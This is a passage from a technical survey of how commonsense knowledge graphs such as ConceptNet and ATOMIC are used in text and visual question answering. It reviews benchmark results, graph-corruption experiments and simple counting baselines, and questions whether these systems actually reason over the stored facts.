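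The size of the gain also depends on how well the researchers trained the model without a graph. The 73.1% in the table is low for RoBERTa-large. On the same development questions, Lin and colleagues reported 77.5% for RoBERTa with no graph, and only 77.6% when they fed its encoding of the text into KagNet. *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering* (Ma, Ilievski and colleagues, 2020) lists 78.5% for RoBERTa without a graph, the same as GreaseLM's score with one. These higher scores are probably due in part to the official training set, which has 1,241 more questions. But on the official test, QA-GNN scored 76.1% and RoBERTa 72.1%, so weak training of the baseline is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

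A larger model helped more than a graph did. UnifiedQA, a language model with 11 billion parameters and no graph, scored 79.1% on the official test. Accuracy alone also cannot show that the stored facts produced the gain in systems with graphs, so researchers later tested those systems with corrupted graphs.

### Where the pipeline breaks

Entity linking goes wrong when a word has several senses or adds nothing to the question. One CommonsenseQA question is what sort of pain comes from sitting too close to the television. KagNet matches "close" to a node that also covers closing a door, and "sort" to an irrelevant node. Its graph network can use neighbouring nodes to partly correct the sense of "close", but only if KagNet has retrieved the right ones.

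Every extra match brings in more paths, and most of them are irrelevant. On questions where the program linked more than ten concepts, the graph gave MHGRN almost no benefit. It scored 70.1%, compared with 70.0% for RoBERTa without a graph. QA-GNN scored 73.5% on the same questions when it used relevance scores and 71.5% when it didn't. MHGRN's accuracy also began to fall once Feng and colleagues allowed paths of more than three links.

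Sometimes the necessary path is missing. Zheng and Kordjamshidi give the example of a question about where a student with a guitar would spend a free period. The answer is the music room, but the subgraph has no link between "guitar" and "playing instrument". ConceptNet may lack the link, or the two-link limit may have excluded a longer route. When KagNet finds no path between two concepts, it uses a random vector in place of the path. DRGN instead compares the nodes' vectors at every layer and treats similar nodes as linked. This may restore a missing connection, but the new link has no relation label, so it shows only that the two concepts seem related, not how.

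Retrieval also ignores negation. In the river question, the program matches "wet" but finds no node for "without". If the graph records that waterfalls are wet, the program will retrieve a direct link from the question to the wrong answer. The language model has to account for "without" and reduce the weight of that link.

Yasunaga and colleagues present negation as a strength of QA-GNN, which scored 58.8% on questions with words such as "not" or "unlikely", compared with 54.2% for RoBERTa alone and 54.8% for MHGRN. But its 4.6-point gain over RoBERTa is almost the same as its gain on all questions, and it still scored far lower on negated questions than on the full set. When the researchers added or removed one "not", QA-GNN got several of the rewritten questions right, but it failed on a double negative. It chose "interested" instead of "bored" when asked what you may *not* become if you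 have to read a book that is *not* dry.

KagNet makes some errors because it scores each answer separately, whereas a person compares two plausible options directly. Lin and colleagues also found questions that depend on taste, which no graph of shared knowledge could settle. In one, the official answer is that travelling from new place to new place is likely to be "exhilarating" rather than "exhausting".

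### Turning triples into practice questions

Ma and colleagues instead turned triples from the graphs into multiple-choice questions, trained a language model on them, and tested the model without the graphs. This avoids entity linking and retrieval. The tests were zero-shot, meaning the model had not been trained on any of their training questions.

A program writes each question by putting the head and relation of a triple into ordinary English, and uses the tail as the right answer. The wrong answers are tails of other triples with the same relation. In one question from ATOMIC, Robin "takes the fifth", and the right answer for what Robin wanted to do as a result is to withhold information. The wrong answers are to go to the cinema and to hear what others think. The program rejects a tail as a wrong answer if the graph already stores it as a right one, or if its original head shares a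 significant word with the question. This reduces the risk that a "wrong" answer is also right. The program produced 535,000 training questions from ATOMIC and 157,000 from ConceptNet, WordNet and Wikidata combined.

The model rates each option by how predictable its words are. It hides one word of the combined question and answer at a time, estimates the probability of the hidden word, and averages the logarithms of these probabilities to get a score S. Higher scores are better. Training minimises

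L = (1/m) Σ max(0, η − S_right + S_wrong)

where m is the number of options, the sum covers the wrong ones, and η is the margin by which the right answer should win. With a margin of 1, a right answer at −2 and a wrong one at −2.5 contribute 0.5 to the sum. If the wrong answer falls to −4, it contributes nothing, and training concentrates on harder cases.

The next table gives zero-shot accuracy for RoBERTa-large on three tests. CommonsenseQA comes from ConceptNet, and SocialIQA, a test about social situations, comes from ATOMIC. PhysicalIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, comes from neither. In the "plain sentences" rows, the model was trained to fill in hidden words in the questions and their right answers, with no wrong answers to reject. The last row is for comparison and isn't zero-shot.

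| Training material | CommonsenseQA | SocialIQA | PhysicalIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 47.3% | 67.6% |
| ATOMIC, plain sentences | 43.8% | 53.9% | 65.8% |
| ATOMIC, questions | 64.2% | 63.1% | 72.1% |
| ConceptNet, WordNet and Wikidata, plain sentences | 57.3% | 49.3% | 67.2% |
| ConceptNet, WordNet and Wikidata, questions | 67.9% | 54.8% | 72.0% |
| The test's own training questions | 78.5% | 76.6% | 79.2% |

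The graph closest to each test raised its score the most, or nearly the most. But questions made from ATOMIC also raised the CommonsenseQA score by 19 points, while the same facts as plain sentences lowered it slightly. Most of that gain therefore probably came from practice at choosing between answers, which helped RoBERTa use what it had already learned. ConceptNet's facts raised the CommonsenseQA score by 12 points even as plain sentences. However, some of those sentences may have come from the same triples as the test questions, because Ma and colleagues describe no step to exclude them, though they did exclude the ATOMIC facts behind SocialIQA's test questions.

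Gaps in the graphs make some of the practice questions unfair. One asks what "a person can" do and offers three answers, all valid, but the graph had stored only one for that head. Five researchers who tried a sample agreed with the official answer about 80% of the time. When Ma and colleagues kept only the ATOMIC questions that were hardest for a model, the CommonsenseQA score fell from 64.2% to 46.4%. Many of these questions were hard because an answer marked wrong was right, so the filter had raised the share of flawed questions.

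*CAR* reduces this problem by grouping events into broader concepts. Suppose the question is what PersonX wants after arriving at a bar, and the right answer is to relax. The older method could take "have a drink" from a triple about a casino and use it as a wrong answer. CAR groups bars and casinos together as places of entertainment, so it excludes that option. It also generates questions from the broader concepts. This raised RoBERTa's CommonsenseQA score from 64.2% to 66.3%, slightly below the 67.9% from ConceptNet-based questions. *Multi-hop Commonsense Knowledge Injection Framework for Zero-Shot Commonsense Question Answering* (2023) extends the method to questions that require several triples.

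CAR's results with DeBERTa, a newer model of similar size, are further evidence that such training teaches a model how to answer. DeBERTa scored 25.4% on CommonsenseQA before training on CAR's practice questions, barely above the 20% expected from guessing, and 69.3% afterward. ATOMIC contains few facts about where things are found, the subject of almost half the test questions, so DeBERTa probably already had a fair amount of the relevant knowledge. ChatGPT scored 74.5% in the same 2023 comparison without practice questions from a graph.

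## Whether question-answering systems rely on the facts

QA-GNN's gain on CommonsenseQA may have little to do with ConceptNet's facts. Training with an extra network might have helped for some other reason, or the graph might only indicate roughly which answer is most related to the question. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by damaging the graph, simplifying the network and replacing ConceptNet with another source.

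### Corrupting the graph after training

If a system reasons over stored facts, false facts should mislead it. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested this on MHGRN and on RN, a simpler network that also works with paths. They trained each system with the original ConceptNet, using a small BERT model for the text, then froze it so that it could learn nothing more. Next they altered every triple in the graph in one of five ways:

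- **Swapping relations:** two triples exchange their relations.
- **Replacing relations:** each triple gets the relation that a separate scoring model considers least plausible for its head and tail.
- **Rewiring edges:** each edge leads to a node that was not previously a neighbour of the head.
- **Deleting edges:** only ten edges remain in the whole graph.
- **Learned replacement:** a program learns by trial and error to choose implausible relations that keep the system's accuracy high.

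The table gives accuracy on CommonsenseQA and on OpenBookQA, a set of four-choice questions about elementary science.

| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (text model alone) | 53.4% | 53.4% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Original | 56.9% | 57.2% | 66.8% | 68.0% |
| Relations swapped | 53.4% | 53.4% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
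| Relations replaced | 53.4% | 52.2% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Edges rewired | 53.4% | 52.2% | 66.6% | 67.0% |
| Edges deleted | 52.2% | 51.0% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Learned replacement | 55.2% | 55.5% | 67.3% | 67.7% |

On OpenBookQA, the graph appeared to add about five or six points, but almost all of that gain remained when the graph was cut to ten edges. With so few edges, the system can't be looking up the relevant facts. Training alongside a graph may have changed how the rest of the system works, though the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

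On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the four simple alterations eliminated the whole gain, as expected if the system uses the facts. Learned replacement kept just over half of the gain, although its triples were about as implausible as those from simple replacement (both scored about 0.3, compared with 0.94 for the original graph). The program's reward increased when the system answered correctly, so the program could search for false labels that the network happens to process like true ones. This suggests that the labels affect the network, but can improve its answers without making sense to a person.

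Raman and colleagues also checked the paths that MHGRN offers as explanations. From each set, they took 30 questions that MHGRN had answered correctly and found the path with the highest weight for every answer option. Three people rated how much sense each path made and how relevant it was to the question and answer, from 0 to 1.

| Paths from | CommonsenseQA, makes sense | CommonsenseQA, relevant | OpenBookQA, makes sense | OpenBookQA, relevant |
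|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Learned replacement | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

One question concerned James, who decided not to print his cards because he wanted to be more personal. The right answer is "handwritten", and the original path linked "print" to "handwritten" as its antonym. The altered path linked them with NotDesires instead, which makes no sense, but MHGRN still chose the right answer.

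The relevance scores are low partly because most of the paths led to wrong answers. If a path could be relevant only when it led to the right answer, the highest possible score on CommonsenseQA would be 0.2. The raters also agreed only slightly better than chance (0.19, where 1 is perfect). Even so, the original paths scored little higher than the false ones, so a high weight in MHGRN is weak evidence that a path explains the answer.

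### A network that only counts

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, investigated how much of a graph network the task requires. They retrained KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, a technique called pruning. Accuracy rose by less than two points in all three, even though the layers that take in the nodes' starting vectors shrank almost to nothing. Those vectors are the network's main source of information about what "river" or "bridge" means. In QA-GNN, the layers that encode relation labels and where each node came from kept much more of their weight.

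GreaseLM did badly with random starting vectors, which seems to conflict with this result. But Wang and colleagues didn't prune GreaseLM, and feeding a network meaningless vectors may do more harm than letting it learn to ignore them.

The graph soft counter is a much simpler replacement for graph networks such as QA-GNN's, and it holds only one number per node. A small network gives each link a value between 0 and 1, using only the relation and the types of the two nodes (question, answer, context or other). In the first round, the counter adds up the values of each node's links. In the second, it increases each link's value by the number held by the node at its far end, then adds up each node's links again. The context node's total is the graph's score for that answer, and the system adds it to RoBERTa's score. The counter has about 3,000 parameters, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN's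 graph network.

Take the question about standing on a river without getting wet, and suppose the program has matched only "river" and "water" in it. ConceptNet links "river" by AtLocation to both "bridge" and "waterfall". Suppose it also links "water" to "waterfall" by RelatedTo. The values below are made up, and each link has the same value in both directions:

- context node to a question word: 0.2
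- context node to the answer: 0.3
- AtLocation between a question word and the answer: 0.4
- RelatedTo between a question word and the answer: 0.1

In the bridge example, "river" gets 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 in the first round, "water" gets 0.2, and "bridge" gets 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. In the second round, the context node gets (0.2 + 0.6) + (0.2 + 0.2) + (0.3 + 0.7) = 2.2.

| | Bridge | Waterfall |
|---|---|---|
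| "River" after round one | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "Water" after round one | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Answer after round one | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Context node after round two | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| RoBERTa's score (made up) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Total | 3.7 | 3.4 |

The counter scores the waterfall higher because it has one more link to the question, but RoBERTa's score is enough to put the bridge first overall. The words on the nodes affect which links the program retrieves but not how it counts them. If the nodes were "sofa" and "cushion", joined by the same relations, the graph's score would be the same.

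On the in-house CommonsenseQA test, the counter scored 74.5% and QA-GNN 73.4%. On OpenBookQA, they scored 70.3% and 67.8%. On the official CommonsenseQA test, the counter led by only 0.1 points, about one question. Small differences like this mean little, because two training runs of the same counter agreed on the right answer for only 69% of the in-house questions. Wang and colleagues also tried an even cruder method, which counted the links of each kind in the subgraph and passed the counts to a small network. It scored 74.1%.

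These results show that matching QA-GNN's accuracy on these tests doesn't require a large graph network. QA-GNN itself may do more than count, since two methods can reach the same score in different ways, but the pruning results make it more likely that it does something similarly simple.

Wang and colleagues present the link values as a way to see which links are important to the counter. However, the nine highest values all belong to links between two question concepts, such as 0.96 for a reversed Desires link. Those links are largely the same for all five answers, so they raise every score by about the same amount. Links between a question concept and an answer concept do more to separate the answers, but none has a value above 0.31.

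### The same paths as text and as an image

VisKG-LM, the 2026 system from Peng and colleagues, gives a language model a picture of the graph. It writes out the subgraph for each answer as paths with relation labels, merging paths that begin the same way. It then draws this text on a square image, keeping each path's order and branches visible. An image encoder built for documents converts the image into 832 vectors, which the system stores. RoBERTa processes the question and answer as ordinary text and uses the stored vectors only in its last layer.

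On the in-house CommonsenseQA test, VisKG-LM scored 75.2%, while RoBERTa scored 71.0% when it received the same paths as text and 68.7% with no graph. VisKG-LM and the text version used the same facts, so the 4.2-point gap between them came from how the system presented and processed them. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because it was only half a point on the development questions. It also disappeared on the test when VisKG-LM used a general-purpose image encoder and scored 71.0%.

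Peng and colleagues then corrupted a graph of diseases and drugs and tested the system on MedQA, a set of four-choice medical exam questions. They replaced relation labels, deleted edges or replaced the names of nodes other than those matched in the question and answer. They did this to 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the graph and retrained the system each time. The table shows the results at 100%.

| System | Intact graph | Relations replaced | Edges deleted | Other nodes renamed |
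|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreaseLM | 38.4% | 38.5% | 38.2% | 38.4% |
| VisKG-LM | 42.7% | 42.3% | 42.6% | 42.4% |

The largest loss in the table is about four questions out of 1,273. The language model without a graph scored 37.2%, so VisKG-LM kept nearly all of its gain even when every relation label was wrong.

Unlike Raman and colleagues' test, this one used a medical graph rather than a commonsense one and trained the systems on the corrupted data. A system trained only on false facts can learn to disregard them, even if it might have used true ones. The test therefore shows that VisKG-LM could reach this accuracy without true facts, but not that the version trained on the intact graph ignored them. Peng and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence of robustness to unexpected errors.

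Removing the relation labels lowered the MedQA score by two points, far more than replacing them with wrong ones did. The presence of a label seems to have mattered more than whether it was correct.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in other systems. In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, they trained and tested several language models with either matching triples or random ones, mostly from encyclopaedic and specialist graphs. Across 12 datasets, the models given random triples did about as well. On a test of classifying names in sentences, BERT scored 73.6 without extra knowledge. ERNIE, a version of BERT that takes in facts from a graph, scored 75.3 with matching facts, 75.4 with random facts and 75.1 with random numbers instead. Fu and colleagues suggest that the extra input acts as noise, which can help a model by making it less likely to memorise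 its training examples. Their models are old and small, so the result may not apply to current ones.

### Word associations and the problem of circularity

In *Commonsense Knowledge in Word Associations and ConceptNet*, Liu, Cohn and Frermann (2021) replaced ConceptNet with a network of word associations that was not designed to store facts. It came from a study in which more than 90,000 people saw a word, such as "camping", and gave up to three words that came to mind, such as "hike" or "trail". The links have no labels like UsedFor or AtLocation and record only that one word prompted another, and whether the reverse also happened. Only 6% of ConceptNet's links also appear in this network.

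They gave each source to RN, combined with a language model called ALBERT.

| System | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT alone | 73.8% | 63.5% |
| With ConceptNet | 75.6% | 64.7% |
| With word associations | 74.4% | 66.4% |

Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between ConceptNet and the unlabelled associations. Each figure averages only three training runs, so the test could have missed a modest difference. Still, the two sources gave similar benefits, which suggests that RN gained little from labels describing how concepts were related. Reducing ConceptNet's relations from 17 types to seven or one also raised RN's accuracy.

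Workers wrote CommonsenseQA's questions from ConceptNet's links, so the graph always contained a triple joining a question's main concept to the right answer. Using CommonsenseQA as evidence for ConceptNet's value is therefore open to the objection that it is circular, because the test cannot show how often ConceptNet would lack the fact that an ordinary question requires.

The wrong answers may give the graph a further advantage, since the worker made up one of them and ConceptNet may not link it to the main concept. A program could then rule out the unlinked option and guess among the other four. It would be right 25% of the time instead of 20%, without using the rest of the question.

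Graph systems show smaller gains on tests that are independent of ConceptNet. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Great Truths are Always Simple*, measured QA-GNN at 78.1% on SocialIQA, compared with 78.3% for RoBERTa alone. On PhysicalIQA the scores were 78.2% and 77.5%. Graph systems have gained more on OpenBookQA, which is also independent of ConceptNet, but Raman and colleagues found that nearly all of that gain remained after they deleted the graph's edges.

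### The case that the graph still matters

Defenders of the graphs can point out that relation labels mattered in some experiments. QA-GNN lost about a point without them, and swapping them removed the whole gain in Raman and colleagues' CommonsenseQA test. Wang and colleagues' pruning also kept the layers that encode them. But in Liu and colleagues' results, RN did better with fewer labels. How much the labels matter probably depends on the network, and perhaps on how well it can learn so many relations from a few thousand questions.

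A second reply is that counting relevant links still uses information from the graph. The counter would have nothing to count if ConceptNet didn't link rivers to bridges. Jiang and colleagues provide good evidence for this reply. They tested a graph network without its language model and found that shrinking each node's vector to a single number did no harm, while removing many of the links lowered accuracy considerably. They then built SAFE, which counts paths of up to two links between question and answer concepts. SAFE ignores the names of the nodes but keeps the relations, and it learns a value for each kind of path:

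graph score = f(Σ value of path type × number of such paths)

Here f is a small network that keeps the total from becoming too large or small. Paths containing Causes or CapableOf tended to get higher values than paths containing RelatedTo. SAFE, which has about 4,700 parameters, scored 74.0% on the in-house CommonsenseQA test, and its advantage was greater with less training data. With a tenth of the training questions, it scored 56.5%, compared with 42.8% for RoBERTa alone and 37.8% for QA-GNN. With the same reduction in data on OpenBookQA, SAFE was only 1.8 points ahead of RoBERTa. Much of its advantage on CommonsenseQA may therefore come from the way workers wrote those questions.

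I think the second reply is right about the graph but doesn't rescue the stronger claim about reasoning.

Counting the links between a question and an answer measures how closely they are associated, which word associations can also measure. The count can't establish, for example, that standing on a bridge keeps a person dry.

The graph's value also varies from question to question. In *SalKG*, Chan, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared each system with a version that had no graph and recorded, for every training question, whether the graph made it more confident in the right answer. Training the system to predict when the graph and its parts would be useful then raised CommonsenseQA accuracy by up to 2.8 points, so an average gain can hide questions on which the graph hurts performance.

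Recent large language models rely on triples in at least one setting. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested six models, including GPT-5, on questions about Wikidata. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the right answer, they scored 0.63 with 50 correct triples in the prompt, 0.30 with no triples and 0.23 with 50 unrelated ones. Replacing about half of the triples made almost no difference as long as those leading to the answer remained. But these questions asked for encyclopaedic facts, and for 92 of the 125 the triples contained the answer, so a model could copy it. A commonsense graph seldom states the answer so directly.

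## How a graph supports inference from images and video

A program that answers questions about text can look up the words in a graph directly, but one that works on images must first produce the words by recognising objects, and any of them may be wrong. The graph can then supply facts that the picture doesn't show, or make some readings of the picture more likely than others.

### From pixels to triples

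Suppose a frame from a kitchen video shows a person holding a plate beside an open dishwasher. An object detector returns the labels "person", "plate" and "dishwasher". A second model builds a scene graph, a structured description of the objects in an image and the relations between them:

- (person, holding, plate)
- (plate, next to, dishwasher)

These look like ConceptNet's triples, but they concern this plate rather than plates in general. The program links each object to the node with the same name and retrieves that node's triples. Suppose it finds these three, made up for the example:

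- (dishwasher, UsedFor, cleaning dishes)
- (plate, AtLocation, cupboard)
- (plate, RelatedTo, earthquake)

A filter compares the three facts about "plate" with the kitchen setting and drops the one about earthquakes, which belongs to another sense of the word. The program adds the other two to the scene graph, a step called enrichment. The enriched graph now contains a purpose and a destination that the camera didn't record, so the program can infer that the person is either loading the dishwasher or putting clean plates away. Both are normal, so the graph alone isn't enough to tell which is happening, and the program has to check the image for food on the plate.

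Mahmud and colleagues divide such systems into four stages: perception, retrieval of knowledge, fusion of the two, and reasoning. An early mistake affects every later stage. If the detector labels a dishwasher an oven, the program retrieves facts about baking.

GB-Net, from *Bridging Knowledge Graphs to Generate Scene Graphs* (Zareian, Karaman and Chang, 2020), treats the scene graph as one instance of a commonsense graph. It has to link each object and relation in the picture to its general concept, and it can revise these links as it runs. *Dual Embodied-Symbolic Concept Representations for Deep Learning* (2022) describes the links as bridges that run in both directions. A graph neural network passes information across the bridges and within each graph, updates the bridges, and repeats. If an object first linked to "oven" is full of plates, this process could move its link to "dishwasher".

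Object labels also leave out an object's condition, such as whether a door is open. Gouidis, Papoutsakis and colleagues (2023), in *Recognizing Unseen States of Unknown Objects by Leveraging Knowledge Graphs*, used a commonsense graph to recognise conditions for which they had no example photographs. They collected the nodes around words such as "open" and trained a graph neural network to turn those nodes into the final layer of an image classifier. They then trained the rest of the classifier on photographs of other conditions. The classifier uses the graph as a guide to how conditions relate to one another, rather than to look up facts about doors. It can recognise an open door even if the training photographs include no doors and nothing open. The method beat earlier ones on four datasets, although the researchers warn that general-purpose graphs bring in noise.

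### Combining the picture with background knowledge

Let x be the visual evidence, k the background knowledge and y a possible outcome. If x and k are independent given y, the corrected form of the formula from Mahmud and colleagues is

P(y | x, k) ∝ P(y | x) × P(y | k) / P(y)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, which gives P(y | x, k) ∝ P(x, k | y) × P(y). Because x and k are independent given y, we can split P(x, k | y) into P(x | y) × P(k | y). By Bayes' rule again, the first factor is proportional to P(y | x) / P(y) and the second to P(y | k) / P(y). Multiplying their product by P(y) gives P(y | x) × P(y | k) / P(y).

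*Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2021) derives the same rule for combining detections from an ordinary camera and a thermal one. In its example, the probability that a shape is a person is 80% from one camera and 70% from the other. The combined probability is 90%, because two sources that agree should produce more confidence than either alone.

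The example of the cat and the glass shows why the division matters. In this invented case, 10% of glasses on tables end up spilled. A vision model puts the probability of a spill at 60% based on the cat's raised paw, while general knowledge about cats near glasses puts it at 30%.

| | Spill | No spill |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence, P(y) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| From the picture, P(y \| x) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
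| From background knowledge, P(y \| k) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Product divided by P(y) | 1.80 | 0.31 |
| Rescaled | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Both sources put the probability of a spill well above its usual 10%, so combining them raises it to 85%. Without the division, the products would be 0.18 and 0.28, and rescaling them would give a spill a probability of only 39%. The background knowledge would then lower the estimate based on the picture, even though it also makes a spill more likely.

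The 85% figure assumes that the vision model's estimate and the background knowledge are independent. If the model learned from thousands of pictures of cats and glasses, its 60% may already reflect what cats tend to do, and multiplying by the background knowledge would count the same information twice. If the model has already learned everything in k, the right answer remains 60%. Chen, Shi and colleagues found that their rule often worked well even without strict independence, but they were combining detectors rather than a detector and a graph.

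Baier, Ma and Tresp (2018), in *Improving Visual Relationship Detection using Semantic Modeling of Scene Descriptions*, applied a similar formula to whole triples such as (man, riding, elephant). They multiplied the visual scores for the triple's three parts by a prior, the triple's estimated probability before the image is considered, and divided by the frequency of each label. They estimated the prior by counting triples in 4,000 labelled images and used link-prediction models to extend it to rare combinations. For instance, if people often ride motorcycles in the training images, these models can infer that people may also ride bicycles.

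An earlier system found 2.7% of the labelled triples among its top 100 guesses for each image when it used only visual scores, and 18.1% when it also used a prior based on word similarity. Baier and colleagues reached 20.2% with ComplEx but only 16.1% with DistMult, probably in part because DistMult ignores the direction of a triple.

Knowing which triples are likely therefore helps a great deal, but this knowledge came from labelled images much like the test images, which ConceptNet would fit less closely. *Learning Visual Commonsense for Robust Scene Graph Generation* (2020) makes the related objection that systems built on ConceptNet and similar sources are limited by the incompleteness of those sources, and trains a network on labelled scenes instead.

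### Correcting a scene graph with rules

Most scene-graph models score each pair of objects separately, so they can produce graphs that make no sense as a whole. In one photograph, a model labeled eight people as driving the same train. *Visual Commonsense Driven Knowledge Refinements for Scene Graph Generation* (Neau, Baloch and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to correct such errors after the model has produced a graph, without retraining the model.

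One program finds rules by counting patterns in the training labels. Spatial rules limit where objects can be, so someone holding a cup has to overlap with it in the picture. Functional rules limit how many objects can share a relation, so a train has at most one driver. The program also looks for logical rules, such as "if A is above B, then B is below A", but it found none of this kind because people seldom label the same relation in both directions. On a dataset called PSG, it collected 105,829 rules and kept the 32,665 that did not make a model's predictions worse overall in a trial. A logic solver then picks the set of relations that obeys the rules and retains as much of the model's original confidence as possible. In a photograph of a train where the model had predicted more than one driver, the solver changed the extra drivers to people sitting on the train.

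The share of relations that broke a rule fell from 11.6% to 0.95% on PSG. The solver is designed to reduce this share, so the drop isn't independent evidence of better graphs. A combined measure of how many labelled relations the model recovered, which gives weight to both rare and common relations, rose only from 29.6 to 30.7. When Neau and colleagues traced the effects of individual rules, they counted 685 changes from wrong to right and 566 from right to wrong. In almost 250,000 other cases, the relation counted as wrong both before and after. Many of those changes may have been real improvements, because the labels leave out most of what is true in a picture. For example, describing the people on the train as sitting earned no credit, because nobody had labelled them that way.

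The rules also depend on accurate boxes. In another photograph, someone is holding a cup, but the box around that person leaves out the hand. The solver found no overlap and removed a correct relation.

These rules express common sense, but they come from the dataset, not from an external graph. Neau and colleagues argue that outside knowledge often fits a dataset's statistics badly. They also cite earlier work in which language models, when asked to check each relation, sometimes rejected "window on bus" as physically impossible.

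### Outside knowledge in visual question answering

Answering some questions about a picture requires a fact that isn't in it. If someone points to a sheep and asks what a female one is called, a program has to recognise the sheep and also know the word "ewe". OK-VQA is a set of such questions, which are open-ended rather than multiple-choice. *KRISP* (Marino, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that combines a graph with a language model to answer them.

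KRISP runs four image classifiers that together cover about 4,000 objects, places, parts and attributes. Its graph draws on ConceptNet, DBpedia, Visual Genome and a collection of facts about parts. Marino and colleagues kept only edges between concepts that appeared in the training questions and answers or that the classifiers could recognise. This left about 36,000 edges and 8,000 nodes, few enough for a graph neural network to process the whole graph for every question without a retrieval step.

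In KRISP, each node starts with three inputs: whether its word appears in the question, the classifiers' confidence that what the word names appears in the image, and a vector for the word's meaning. It also receives a summary from a version of BERT that processes both the question and the image. The network then passes information along the edges and scores every node as a possible answer. BERT also scores possible answers, and KRISP outputs the one with the highest score from either source.

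| Version | Accuracy on OK-VQA |
|---|---|
| BERT with images, no graph | 29.3% |
| KRISP with random edges | 30.2% |
| KRISP | 32.3% |
| KRISP, ignoring the graph's answers | 31.5% |

The random version kept all the nodes and the whole network but connected the nodes arbitrarily. It lost about two of the three points that the graph had added, so most of the gain depended on the real edges. This is better evidence that the stored facts help than the tests on medical questions, where a system kept nearly all its gain with false relations.

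In the last row, BERT's own answers in the trained system scored more than two points higher than those of BERT trained alone, even though BERT receives nothing from the graph network when it answers. The graph seems to have helped mainly by improving BERT during training, and only partly by supplying answers at test time.

The graph also helped less as the rest of the system learned more. When Marino and colleagues first trained BERT on a large set of ordinary questions about images, the system scored 37.1% without the graph and 37.8% with it. Training the graph network on the same questions raised the second score to 38.9%, still a smaller gain than the graph had provided without this training.

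Ambiguous words also cause errors here. KRISP labelled a woman in the navy a marine, and Marino and colleagues suspect that facts about navy as a colour caused the mistake.

### What happened before and after a picture

ConceptNet and the other sources in KRISP contain few facts about why people do things or what they will do next. ATOMIC contains many, but its events have no pictures. *VisualCOMET* attaches about 1.4 million inferences to 59,356 film stills, covering what probably happened before each still, what may happen next, and what the people in it want.

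Crowd workers first described two or three events in each still, along with the place and the people's intentions. Other workers then watched short clips from just before and after the still and wrote what might have happened at those times. The clips helped them avoid true but useless inferences, such as that a person had to be born first. Workers also marked whom each event was about, which matters in a crowded scene.

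This collection doesn't cover new pictures, so the researchers trained GPT-2 to generate inferences for them, much as COMET generates tails. Judges looked at 200 stills and marked each inference as likely or unlikely.

| What the model received | Judged likely |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.6% |
| Event and place, as text | 50.1% |
| Image, event and place | 61.0% |
| Image only | 38.2% |
| Human-written inferences, for comparison | 81.4% |

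Adding the picture to a written description raised the model's score by 11 points. In one still, a man looks worried as he makes a phone call. The model given only the text predicted that he wanted to relieve his boredom, while the model given both the text and the picture predicted that there might be a criminal nearby.

The model could infer fairly well from an event that a person had described, but its score fell by 23 points without the description. Having a model describe the event first didn't solve this, because inferences from those descriptions scored only 36.0%. This 2020 system was limited more by difficulty recognising events than by a lack of common sense about them.

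### ConceptNet and kitchen videos

*HD-EPIC* (2025) is a harder test, with 26,650 five-choice questions about long first-person cooking videos. Guessing would score 20%. Two language models given only the text scored about 26.5%, Gemini Pro given the video scored 37.6%, and a sample of people scored 90.3%.

Taluzzi, Gesualdi and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Graphs*, added ConceptNet to a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images or video. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash throughout. For each question, it first listed the relevant objects, and each object became the starting point of a small graph. A program then built the graph and turned it into text:

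1. It followed ConceptNet's edges outwards for three steps, using synonyms and similar terms only in the first.
2. It rescaled the edge weights to run from 0 to 1 and kept edges above 0.7. The rescaling was by rank, so this roughly means the top 30% of edges, not those with an original weight above 0.7.
3. Where several edges joined the same two nodes, it kept the one with the highest weight.
4. It wrote each path as a sentence, such as "cupboard is used for storing dishes".
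5. It compared the paths with reference sentences about kitchens and kept up to 30 of the closest for each object.

Gemini received these paths with the video and the question. In a separate method, Gemini wrote scene graphs of the video, with timed actions such as pouring milk from one container into another, and then answered the question from the graphs without the video.

| Category | Video only | Video and ConceptNet | Scene graphs only |
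|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 40.8% | 49.5% | 63.6% |
| Ingredient | 45.2% | 45.8% | 39.7% |
| Nutrition | 33.7% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| Action | 48.1% | 47.9% | 32.0% |
| 3D perception | 29.4% | 34.3% | 41.8% |
| Object motion | 17.5% | 19.4% | 30.2% |
| Gaze | 30.5% | 31.5% | 23.8% |
| Overall | 35.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |

ConceptNet raised the overall score by three points. Recipes gained the most, nearly nine points, probably because general knowledge of cooking helps a model identify the step in the video. Even there, scene graphs helped far more. The study didn't test irrelevant or false paths, so part of the gain may have come from the list of objects or the longer prompt. The questions may also give ConceptNet few chances to help. *Minerva-Ego* (2026), which reuses the videos, points out that a program generated the HD-EPIC questions from templates and that they don't focus on multi-step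 reasoning.

Taluzzi and colleagues then tried different combinations on 50 questions of each of the 30 types.

| Input | With video | Without video |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 36.6% | 27.1% |
| Scene graphs | 35.6% | 38.9% |
| Both | 35.1% | 28.7% |

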